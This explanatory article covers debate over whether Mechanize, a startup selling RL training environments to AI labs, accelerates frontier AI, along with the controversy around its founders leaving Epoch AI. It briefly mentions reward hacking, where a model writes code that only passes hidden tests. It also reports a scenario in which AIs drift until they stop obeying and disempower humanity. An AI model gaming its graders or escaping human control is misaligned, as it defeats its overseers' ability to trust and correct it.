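# Do small AI startups like Mechanize speed up frontier AI progress?

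## What Mechanize sells and why its founders want faster AI

Mechanize is a San Francisco startup that builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise doing jobs. It sells these simulations to frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Since Mechanize launched in April 2025, people who follow AI closely have argued over whether such a small firm can speed up AI progress at all, and whether that would be bad.

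Many people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control want more time for safety research, so they think a firm that speeds up the arrival of powerful systems does harm. Mechanize's founders want those systems sooner because they expect them to bring wealth and medical advances. Others think somebody else would do the same work if Mechanize didn't, so they consider the dispute overblown. They doubt that the firm has much counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with Mechanize and what would have happened without it.

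The founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and forecasts its economic effects. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett did research there. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had left Epoch by the time Mechanize launched and that the other two planned to stay about another month. In its launch post, Mechanize named "the full automation of the economy" as its goal and promised to build the simulated workplaces, tests and data that AI models would need for it. The founders measured their market by total wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

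On its website, Mechanize lists its investors as Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison (co-founder of the payments company Stripe), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, and Marcus Abramovitch. It describes its customers only as "the leading AI labs".

### How an RL environment works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make behaviour that scored well more likely. An RL environment is the simulated workplace where the model does this, including the tasks, tools and a grader. Besiroglu compared making one to creating "a very boring video game".

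In an invented but typical task, a model has to let customers of an online shop filter their past orders by date. The environment contains the shop's code and a written request for the feature, and the model has tools to open and edit files, run commands and start the shop to try it out. The model reads the code, finds the page that lists orders, changes the database query, adds a date field, runs whatever tests it can find and submits the result. One complete attempt like this is called a rollout.

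The grader, which can be a program, a rubric or another model, then scores the attempt. Here it is a set of tests that check whether a search for March returns only March's orders, what happens if the end date comes before the start date, and whether the checkout still works. The tests are hidden from the model because it might otherwise write code that does nothing except pass them. Suppose the score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

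A single score carries little information, so the lab runs the task many times. In one common method, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If the model tries eight times and succeeds twice, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The lab repeats this over a great many tasks.

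If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) therefore expected training to start with records of human professionals at work, so that the model sometimes succeeds, and then continue with RL.

Mechanize doesn't train models. By its own account, it only supplies the environments, although The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* described it as training agents. The lab runs the rollouts, pays for the computing power and updates its own model. Any effect Mechanize has on frontier progress therefore depends on how much more a lab's model gains from practising on Mechanize's tasks than on whatever else the lab could have used.

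Good tasks are hard to make, mostly because the grader is hard to build. Checking whether new code passes a thorough set of existing tests is easy. It is much harder to judge whether the code will be maintainable in two years, whether the model made an early design decision that can't be undone later, or whether it understood a customer who did not quite know what they wanted. A model trained only on work a program can check may become a good assistant but a poor independent engineer. In May 2025 the founders also complained that the workplaces were crude. Most could not handle several agents working together, and the standard connector to the office chat program Slack lacked search and notifications.

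### From the launch to Google's deal

- **April 2025.** The founders announced Mechanize, and angry replies followed within days, some of them directed at Epoch AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, strongly disagreed with many of Besiroglu's and Erdil's arguments, though he found excellent points among them.
- **May 2025.** The founders published their essay on software engineering, which they had chosen as the first occupation to automate. That choice drew fresh criticism, because AI research is itself largely software work.
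- **June 2025.** Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) relayed a New York Times report in which Besiroglu said that the company wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible".
- **August 2026.** Google was negotiating for Mechanize's technology and some of its staff, according to a Business Insider story that SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) picked up on 5 August. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* described the plan as a set of hires plus a non-exclusive licence, and so not an acquisition of the company.
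- **September 2026.** Google completed the deal, as IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's, announced on the 12th. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten engineers reportedly joined too. Earlier in the year Mechanize had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, a third of the sum under discussion with Google.

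### The case for automating everything sooner

Mechanize's founders mainly argue that AI should come quickly. They also argue, in the essay *The future of AI is already written*, that the technology would come whatever they did, a defence that does not depend on faster AI being good.

The founders think most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour, because there is so much more of it than scientific research. In their launch post, they bet against the idea of a country of geniuses in a data center, an image popularised by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a mass of AI scientists producing breakthroughs. Scientists earn a small part of that $60 trillion in wages, while clerks, programmers, accountants and managers together earn far more. In 2025 AI could do only fragments of those workers' jobs, because it was unreliable and lost track during long tasks. The founders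 predicted that completely automating labour would bring "explosive economic growth", higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine.

The founders thought the main obstacle was a lack of suitable data. Labs had trained models on internet text, which taught them language but did not make them dependable workers. Erdil and colleagues compared software engineering in 2025 to trying to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on all the text available in 1980, when no amount of computing power would have made up for the shortage of data. Models trained with RL did well on the narrow tasks they had practised and badly on others. The founders attributed this to having too few environments, which were also too simple. They expected broader skills to appear as the environments grew richer, much as broad language ability had appeared with more text. Eventually, they thought, a model might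 learn on the job without a custom grader.

Mechanize's founders predicted that a lack of realistic environments would soon hold RL back severely, and wrote that the company's immediate goal was to remove that bottleneck and "accelerate progress toward a fully automated economy". Acceleration is therefore the purpose of the business rather than a regrettable side effect. If the founders are right about the bottleneck, whoever relieves it has a real influence on the pace of AI, at least until other suppliers catch up.

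Erdil and colleagues thought software engineering might be among the first white-collar jobs to be heavily automated and among the last to disappear. They expected engineers to move towards planning, testing and coordination. Compilers took over the writing of machine code long ago, and employment in software still grew.

The founders' answer on jobs is weaker. Dyos reported that Besiroglu told TechCrunch wages could rise because people would be more valuable in roles AI cannot perform. That may well be true while automation is partial, but Mechanize says it wants full automation, which would leave no such roles. The founders' answer then depends on Besiroglu's second point, that people also live on rents, dividends and government welfare. But many people own next to nothing, so they would depend entirely on welfare. The founders support ideas such as a universal basic income, though The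 Decoder found no concrete plan for the transition. Barnett argued that the benefits of a richer society outweigh the harm from lost jobs.

### Barnett's exchange with Leong

Mechanize's choice of software engineering alarmed critics because automating it might help set off a software singularity, in which each generation of models helps build a better one, faster than the last, without more hardware. This might happen if AI can do the software side of AI research.

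Barnett answered this on an effective altruism forum. He thought a software singularity was unlikely. Without one, he argued, programming is like any other work, and automating it matters mainly because programmers earn a significant and growing share of white-collar wages.

Barnett then added that his argument did not depend on this premise. Even if he came to expect a singularity, he would not think the work bad in expectation, because he thought accelerating AI was probably good for the world. People alive today would get better medicine, new technology and greater wealth sooner, and he did not think moving faster would predictably do enough lasting damage to cancel those gains.

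Hurrying is worthwhile when B > Δp × L, where B is the gain to people now living from having the technology earlier, L is the loss if AI goes permanently wrong, and Δp is how much hurrying raises the chance of that loss. Barnett only has to show that Δp × L is not predictably large, which is a much weaker claim than that AI is safe, because a danger that is the same in 2035 as in 2040 gives no reason to wait. But if L includes every future generation, a tiny Δp is enough to reverse the result, and Δp isn't zero just because the harm is unpredictable.

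Chris Leong, a critic on the same forum, replied by asking whether Barnett would "bet the house" on there being no singularity. Leong wrote that AI was "already going incredibly fast" and asked why anyone would speed it up further, and whether Barnett thought the current pace was too slow or feared that it would slow down. Leong allowed that a very long wait for advanced AI could justify speeding it up, for example to have its help before biotechnology causes a catastrophe. But Leong argued that someone worried about stagnation could wait to start the company until progress had actually stalled.

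Leong's remark about speed does not quite answer Barnett's argument. A cure that arrives a year sooner saves lives whether the progress before it was fast or slow. The remark counts against Barnett only if speed is itself dangerous, because faster progress would leave too little time for safety research and lawmaking. That is a claim about Δp, and Barnett rejects it. Waiting for progress to stall before speeding it up would be a sensible precaution against stagnation, but Barnett wants faster AI because he thinks every year of waiting loses benefits.

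Another participant in the thread defended Barnett against the charge that he was simply cashing in on the AI boom, but doubted that Mechanize was the best choice for an altruist who shared all of Barnett's views. The participant thought such a person could probably find work with more impact, and should give some weight to cooperating with people who think Mechanize's work is dangerous.

### The founders' forecasts

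Mechanize's founders expected AI to advance slowly by the field's standards. According to The Decoder, in 2025 Barnett expected agents that could handle any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected them in 20 to 30. When Patel interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil at the time of the launch, the first chapter was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly what people can.

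In Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, recorded before they left, Erdil and Barnett had argued over how soon AGI would arrive. Erdil was struck that models excelled at mathematics but handled simple practical situations so badly. In one test, a model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, knowing that if a file was empty, all the lower-numbered ones were empty too. The password had to be in the last file, but models opened files at random. Barnett thought that large-scale RL, or training on records of plans being carried out, might fix such failures within years. Erdil replied that nobody yet knew how to produce enough data of that kind, a problem that Mechanize is in effect betting can be solved.

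By November 2026 Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave his median date for full automation as 2040, 14 years away. In 2025 Erdil had given a range of about 2045 to 2055, and in 2023 he had thought AI able to do any remote job was some 40 years off. The three questions are worded somewhat differently, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but each forecast was earlier than the last. Patel is an investor in Mechanize, though he contrasted Erdil's view with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who expects superintelligence in 2027.

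In that conversation Erdil put the chance of a software singularity within three years at 10 to 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil did not think the evidence justified more confidence that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude without more computing power or real-world data. His estimate is consistent with Barnett's word "unlikely", but it is far too high to ignore. At those odds, the founders' case depends heavily on Barnett's fallback argument that acceleration would be good for the world even if the singularity came.

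## What critics objected to, and how Epoch AI answered

Barnett's argument that faster AI is good for the world did not satisfy many people who knew the founders' earlier work. In April 2025 some of them posted in a long thread on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good with money and careers. The opening post called it broadly bad that staff of a safety-focused organisation had left to start a company that brings advanced AI closer. This objection combined the complaint that the product might do harm whoever builds it with the complaint that these particular people might have owed it to their funders and colleagues not to build it. Others suspected that the prospect of wealth had biased the founders' judgement. Participants often moved between these complaints, so a sound answer to one could look like an evasion of another.

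### Less time to make AI safe

Critics think research on controlling AI is well behind research on making it more capable. If Mechanize brings powerful systems forward by six months, safety researchers have six fewer months to catch up.

Some defenders replied that Mechanize was pursuing the less dangerous kind of AI. Abramovitch, who disclosed his investment, wrote in the thread that he worried far more about geniuses in a data center than about economically useful AI. In a reaction that thezvi collected, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed a push towards specialised AI instead of general superintelligence.

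One participant argued that nobody can automate the whole economy with cheap robots without also speeding up the race to superhuman AI researchers. AI research is one of the economy's jobs, and it takes many of the same abilities as other office work. Mechanize had promised to simulate "completing long-horizon tasks that lack clear criteria for success", as well as working with others and changing plans when something goes wrong, all of which an AI researcher needs to do. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called this one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. He also expected autonomy to be the slowest part of AGI to arrive, in which case speeding it up would bring AGI sooner. The defence that Mechanize could automate other work without speeding up AI research became harder to maintain a month later, when the company chose software engineering as its first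 target.

According to thezvi, much depends on how near superintelligence is. If it is decades away, practical automation mainly brings ordinary benefits and hurrying could make sense, but if it is close, the same work leaves less time to prepare. The founders relied on long timelines, and Erdil has since shortened his.

The objection doesn't depend entirely on superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought it reckless to automate the economy without a solution to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work and decisions. Another critic argued that people mostly trade with each other because each side has something to offer. Once human labour is worthless but land and capital are still valuable, the critic said, whoever controls the AIs may gain more by taking people's property than by trading with them.

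Barnett answered that he objects to AIs seizing power by force, which he thinks unlikely. If AIs gain power through legal rights, employment and voluntary trade, he expects the result to be good or at least neutral. Like Besiroglu, he expects people to live largely on income other than wages, in an economy rich enough to support everybody. But that only helps if governments and AIs keep honouring people's claims to the wealth, and the critic argued that they would have less reason to do so.

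The strength of the reaction surprised even some of Mechanize's opponents. Dyos reported that Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement with "You are a traitor". Barnett wrote that someone had also publicly called him a sellout and traitor. Some participants who disagreed with him about AI thought the accusation was unreasonable. Leong thought Elmore had said what many people felt, but preferred to call the founding a betrayal "of sorts".

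If Mechanize doesn't speed up frontier AI progress at all, it doesn't cause the harm described here, although its founders could still have been reckless to try. The accusation of betrayal depends instead on what the founders owed other people.

### What the founders owed their funders and colleagues

Epoch AI relied mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists about $13.3 million in grants between June 2022 and March 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Another $8.5 million followed in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. Critics argued that this money had paid the founders' salaries and helped them build the knowledge and reputation they took into a capabilities company.

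The best version of the objection comes from *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a running page of short posts, which in April 2025 called Mechanize's founding "a massive burning of the commons". A forecasting organisation needs staff who disagree about AI, because a group that all expects catastrophe will produce biased forecasts. It also needs outsiders to share what they know. Both require people to trust that the sceptics on its staff won't use what they learn to profit from the AI boom. After Mechanize's founding, outsiders may say less, managers may avoid hiring sceptics and funders may hesitate. These effects don't depend on Mechanize's product working, so the objection holds even if the firm has no effect on AI progress.

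Leong wanted Epoch's managers to ask whether a candidate was honest, wise and responsible enough to be worth empowering, whatever the candidate's opinions, including on AI timelines. One participant replied that selecting for responsibility conflicts with welcoming different opinions. If researchers are free to disagree about whether AI is dangerous, the participant argued, some will conclude that building it is good and leave to build it. A norm strong enough to stop them would put off the people whose dissent Epoch needs.

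Another participant asked what information the founders had misused, and the critic pressing the point answered that they were "recklessly accelerating AI". So part of the trust objection repeats the objection about harm. The participant also asked whether former OpenAI employees would have misused what they learned there if things they had said or done made people at OpenAI feel less able to speak freely. A loss of openness isn't enough to show that someone behaved badly.

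Barnett denied misusing anything. He said he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI, that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that supported him had no condition about slowing AI. Leong complained that the word "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett thought it unfair to keep pressing an accusation without evidence, and it is hard to see how he could have disproved it.

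He also called it absurd that a past grant should bind him for ever. A critic suggested a weaker, temporary duty. Suppose a young lawyer spends several years learning the trade at an environmental charity, then goes straight to a logging company for a large financial reward. Many people would think that shabby even if the lawyer took no documents, and some governments restrict what officials may do just after leaving office for a similar reason. The critic still leaned towards thinking Barnett had done nothing wrong, because it wasn't clear that Epoch was like the environmental charity.

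When Epoch introduced itself on the forum in 2022, it said its purpose was to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. It didn't promise to slow AI down. But it later asked for donations and advertised jobs on the same forum, where many readers would have assumed it shared their worries. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Epoch had clearly presented safety as a priority. He cited its director, Jaime Sevilla, who had written three months earlier that he took AI risks seriously.

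The founders had given less cause for confusion. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said in a post collected by thezvi that they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration. Lin did not feel betrayed. After speaking with Besiroglu, Ngo partly withdrew an earlier description of the founders as members of the safety community, though he still thought they had benefited from it. The charge of betrayal therefore looks weak against Barnett, who had argued publicly against slowing AI for years, and somewhat stronger against Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch and shared responsibility for how it presented itself.

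### Whether Epoch should have returned money

Another objection concerned Epoch's duties to its donors. In February 2023 Epoch had raised funds to cover its work through September 2025, so it may have been spending safety-minded donors' money after its leaders' views had changed. One participant asked whether those donors would have given money so far ahead had they known those views would change. If not, Epoch might have a moral duty to return the unspent money or give it to another charity.

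The participant compared this to a progressive campaign group that moves to the centre, and argued that such a group shouldn't use progressives' donations to promote its new position. The comparison is imperfect, as the participant recognised, because Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts, and Epoch delivered them. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had turned its focus to AI, would then have to refund its donors too. Long grants let charities plan and keep staff, but also give them more time to change before they have to ask for money again.

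Most of any refund would have gone to Open Philanthropy, which, under its new name, awarded Epoch another $22.7 million in October 2026, the largest grant on Epoch AI's list. Leong had predicted that the affair would probably make fundraising harder, but it evidently did little lasting damage with this donor. Smaller donors may feel differently. Their claim to a refund would depend on what Epoch told them and when its position changed, not on whether Mechanize succeeded.

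Critics also asked whether the founders had developed the company during their working hours at Epoch. Besiroglu and Erdil were still at Epoch when they announced it, so the two jobs overlapped at least briefly. One commenter thought grant-funded salaries had probably supported early work on Mechanize. The commenter looked for proof that the founders had been building it at Epoch and found only research on the economics of automation, which is related to building environments for automation but is different work.

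### The suspicion about money

Leong suggested in June 2025 that the chance to profit from the AI boom might have stopped the founders from considering obvious alternatives. Leong admitted having no way to know whether this had happened, but was suspicious. Derek Shiller, replying to Leong's first post, made a more general point that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives. AI optimists can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, while pessimists have fewer well-paid options. Over time, that could distort a whole field even if everyone in it is honest.

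The usual reply is that the founders held these views before they had a company to defend. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, doubted that this was the whole story and cited a 2023 comment by Barnett. It described a scenario in which people automate most work, retire and hand real power to AIs that are nearly aligned with them. The AIs' values then drift until the AIs stop obeying, and humanity ends up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", and was unsure what to do about it, though he saw some hope in using AI to foresee the danger and plan around it. Kulveit contrasted this comment with the founders' 2025 essay, which treats automation as inevitable, and thought they had found clever justifications for what they were doing.

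Barnett accepted that his views had changed, but said that Kulveit was inferring too much from one comment. He still thought the scenario was the most likely way for AI to go wrong. He said he had worded it badly by failing to separate violent disempowerment from a peaceful transfer of power. That distinction explains the stage at which people willingly hand over control, but it fits the ending less well, because AIs that stop obeying and leave humanity extinct are not completing a voluntary transfer.

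Kulveit's evidence shows a change in emphasis, and probably in opinion, between 2023 and 2025, but it doesn't show that money caused the change. Someone who becomes more optimistic about AI for good reasons is also more likely to found an AI company, so the order of events fits either explanation. Even if money did influence the founders, that would be a reason to check their arguments more carefully, not to think them false.

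### Epoch's answer

Epoch shared Mechanize's announcement on X and wished its departing staff well. The person who started the thread took this as tacit endorsement. Habryka wondered whether the founders had to pay for Epoch's benchmarks. In June, Sevilla set out Epoch's position in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator and that it expected staff with different beliefs to leave for different projects. Besiroglu and three other employees had left to start Mechanize, and another Epoch co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left earlier to create Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Sevilla added that when former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price".

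That describes a policy but doesn't answer Habryka's question. A later forum commenter mentioned a post implying that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. Mechanize does not appear in Epoch AI's list of paid collaborations, but the list may leave out deals under $30,000, and a sale of old work might not count as a collaboration.

In the thread, Sevilla said he was staying at Epoch. He had co-founded it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance, he supported faster development. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover but worried about concentrated power and gradual disempowerment. He stressed that his staff held a range of views and that people who expect superintelligence soon also rely on Epoch's data.

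Another dispute began when Sevilla wrote on X that he "selfishly" cared about his friends and family benefiting from AI, and that explosive growth in 10 years rather than 20 might matter a lot for his older relatives' health. Critics replied that effective altruists are supposed to count everyone's welfare equally. Some compared him to a politician, who may favour his mother at home but not when voting on laws. Defenders answered that Sevilla's relatives would benefit only if everyone else did too, and that politicians often say they want a better world for their children.

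In a thought experiment, Sevilla said he would refuse to wait 100 years for AI even if waiting cut the chance that it was bad for the world from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold, though he didn't think the world faced such a choice. Someone who counts only people alive today might well refuse too, even without elderly relatives, while someone who gives future generations equal weight would probably agree to wait at once. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much future people count. Favouritism plays a small part, since older people have more to gain from hurrying, and a person thinking mainly of them may accept more risk for everyone else.

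### FrontierMath and the question of bias

Critics had attacked Epoch's neutrality a few months before Mechanize existed. In late 2024, Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. A critic complained in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that contributors had not known who was funding the project and had expected the problems to stay private.

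Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed much of this. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for an independent test. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but Epoch had not done so systematically. Friedman, who later invested in Mechanize, had paid for a pilot.

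Sevilla later called the failure to tell contributors a mistake, and it was one regardless of what Mechanize went on to do. He also conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models, and promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access.

Epoch AI describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for society, meaning that it chooses projects to improve public understanding and accepts that some of them will speed AI up or slow it down. That won't reassure anyone who objects to acceleration, because a benchmark can show a lab what to improve whatever its makers intended. One small donor, commenting on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, had considered a similar danger, that Epoch's work would intensify competition by showing companies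 that they were behind, but decided that the labs probably knew already.

Epoch AI still takes money from the companies it measures. It lists work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind (where Besiroglu and Erdil now work) in 2026, and for xAI in 2025. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Epoch says that most of its income comes from grants and donations, and that it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It gives amounts for donations but not for these contracts, so readers can see that there is a conflict of interest but not how large it is.

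A conflict of interest does not by itself show bias. Evidence of bias would be forecasts that keep missing in the same direction, or scores for paying labs that other testers can't reproduce. The 50 problems whose solutions were held back from OpenAI allow one direct check. If OpenAI's models did much better on the other 250 problems than on those 50, and rival models did not, OpenAI's access would be the likely reason. The check is crude, because with only 50 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If it did reveal such a gap, Epoch's neutrality would depend on whether it published the result.

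Epoch AI does publish some findings that are unflattering to its customers. In a November 2026 report listed in its *Our latest work*, it tested six models on real tasks from its own office. None of them, not even the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. The report is better evidence against commercial bias than against a bias in outlook, because a group eager to flatter its customers would be unlikely to publish that finding, but a group inclined to think that AI will take decades to replace workers might.

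In February 2026 Leong still used Epoch as a main source on many questions, but trusted its more subjective research less because some employees had shown bad judgement. Asked what mistakes Epoch had made apart from Mechanize, Leong said some of its analysis had been weak, but had no time to find examples. Leong wanted funders to support a second forecasting organisation. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, replied that several groups, including the evaluator METR and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, already did overlapping work, and that he would welcome more competitors.

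## Would someone else have done it anyway?

The usual answer to the complaint that Mechanize leaves less time to make AI safe is that somebody else would have built the same environments. Spelled out, the replaceability argument runs like this:

1. What matters about founding a firm is its counterfactual impact.
2. Without Mechanize, other firms would have sold the labs much the same environments at about the same time.
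3. So Mechanize makes almost no difference to when powerful AI arrives.
4. So its founders do almost no harm by running it.

Most of the dispute is about the factual question of what other firms in the market would have done. But the conclusion about harm also depends on the assumption that people are responsible only for the consequences of their actions, which is false under many moral theories.

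### From banking to AI labs

The argument entered effective altruism as careers advice. *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours post, describes a car-crash victim who shoves the paramedics aside to treat an injured mother. The victim saves her life but damages her spine, when the paramedics would have healed her completely. 80,000 Hours concluded that someone can do good directly without making a real difference. It argued that traditional ethical careers attract so many able applicants that, for most people, taking one makes "almost zero" difference.

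The same reasoning made harmful jobs look less harmful. In *The replaceability effect*, 80,000 Hours considered an investment banker who gives half of a large salary to charity. If the banker turned the job down, another applicant would take it and probably give away very little. 80,000 Hours granted that some harm remained and warned of a collective action problem if everyone assumes that someone else will do the harmful work. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case. According to a critic on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, he extended it to working for the Nazis, where a decent person could do the job less well than whoever would otherwise have been hired.

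Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the simple version considers only one substitute, when replacements form a chain. The person who would have become the banker takes some other job instead, which pushes a third person elsewhere, and so on.

Three years later, Todd apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), writing that 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view of replaceability and used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have done some of the operations, but nobody knows how many. If replaceability likewise halves the harm someone adds by taking a very harmful job, the remaining half is still a lot of harm. Todd also noted that most non-consequentialist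 theories forbid harming people even if they are about to suffer the same harm anyway, such as by shooting someone just before a hitman does.

80,000 Hours has since applied this to AI in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024). It rejected the excuse that another applicant would do the same work, because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent. As a rule of thumb, it advised against work that mainly hastens transformative AI, with some exceptions. Specialists disagree. Of the 11 experts whose views appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one saw considerations of similar size on both sides, while another saw no plan at all for stopping AGI from destroying the world.

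In its 2024 advice, 80,000 Hours thought that work done after a model's main training was less likely to hasten transformative AI than building bigger models. RL environments belong to that later stage, so this view favors Mechanize. But Mechanize's founders started their company on the opposite bet, that a shortage of environments was what held AI back.

### How much one more firm adds

Economic theory suggests that a newcomer to a market usually displaces some of the existing supply but still increases the total. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by 80,000 Hours, examines how many jobs are added when one more person is willing to do a given type of work. The newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so some other workers leave for different jobs and employers create some new posts.

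Suppose one worker joins a field, and each dollar drop in wages leads *a* workers to leave and employers to create *b* jobs. Wages fall until the departures and new jobs add up to one, so the newcomer adds b / (a + b) jobs. That is half a job if *a* and *b* are equal, and a third of a job if *a* is twice *b*. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the same ratio in terms of elasticities, which measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8.

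The extremes are possible too. If a country fixes the number of places at its medical schools, one more applicant adds no doctors. But some employers hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn calls this threshold hiring and gives the trading firm Jane Street as an example. Someone who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, so the firm gains almost a whole worker. One commenter thought Kuhn overstated this, because even Jane Street would gradually raise its standards as more people went into finance.

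The same reasoning applies with vendors in place of workers and labs in place of employers. If every lab had a fixed budget for environments, Mechanize could only take sales from its rivals, whereas nearly all of its output would be additional if labs bought every environment a model could learn from. If the founders are right about the bottleneck, labs are closer to the second case.

Mechanize's contribution would shrink over time. A rival can't replace a good set of environments in a week, but in two years it can hire engineers, copy what works and win over customers. How replaceable Mechanize is therefore depends partly on how long rivals would take to catch up. Even if they would have done the same work eventually, Mechanize could still speed up AI progress in the meantime.

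### Most ambitious startups fail

Some participants in the forum thread doubted that Mechanize would achieve anything, in which case there would be nothing for another company to replace. One pointed out that the anger assumed Mechanize would succeed. Vicarious, a startup founded in 2010 to build human-level AI, also came up in the thread. It attracted several famous investors, turned to robotics, and sold itself to an Alphabet company in 2022 without having come close to its original goal. Most companies that promise to transform the world don't, so in April 2025 it was reasonable to guess that Mechanize wouldn't either.

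Mechanize can affect the frontier without automating the economy. It only has to sell a lab some environments that teach a model something it would otherwise have learned later. A high chance of failure reduces the expected effect but doesn't eliminate it. For example, a one-in-ten chance of bringing AI forward by 30 days is an expected speedup of three days. Since Google's deal, "commercial failure" no longer describes Mechanize well.

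The expectation that most firms will fail is also hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals would fill the gap. If good environments are so hard to make that most firms fail, a firm that succeeds is hard to replace. Both claims can be true only if many firms are trying. If 20 vendors each have a one-in-five chance of success, about four will succeed, and losing any one vendor would make little difference.

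### Technology on a fixed course

The founders' own defence is broader and doesn't mention rival vendors. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that physics and economic incentives roughly determine which technologies appear and in what order. They compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop, rather than to a ship's captain.

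Their main evidence is that people keep inventing the same things independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities laid out on grids. The founders accepted that countries had restricted nuclear power, but said this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The founders think full automation offers too large an advantage for any country to refuse it for long.

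Even if all of this is right, inventions that must come in a certain order can still come sooner or later. Lenses had to come before telescopes, but the gap could have been five years or five hundred. Barnett and colleagues estimated that enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed by about 2020, and that OpenAI trained it in 2022. They took this as a sign that inventions come soon after they become possible, but two years is a long time to people who want six more months for safety research. They also dismissed the world's restraint on human cloning because it has lasted only about one generation. One of Kulveit's readers replied that delaying superintelligence by a generation might be very useful.

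The cases of simultaneous invention are better evidence about timing. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. If either man had given up, the world would have had a working engine only weeks later. When rivals are that close, one can nearly always replace the other. Mechanize's founders need to show that environment vendors are usually that close, and the history of aluminium isn't evidence of that.

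Other inventions appeared long after they became possible. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago noted that Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but never on carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples are weaker evidence about modern AI, where several rich companies watch each other closely. Drago's more recent examples are more relevant. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return.

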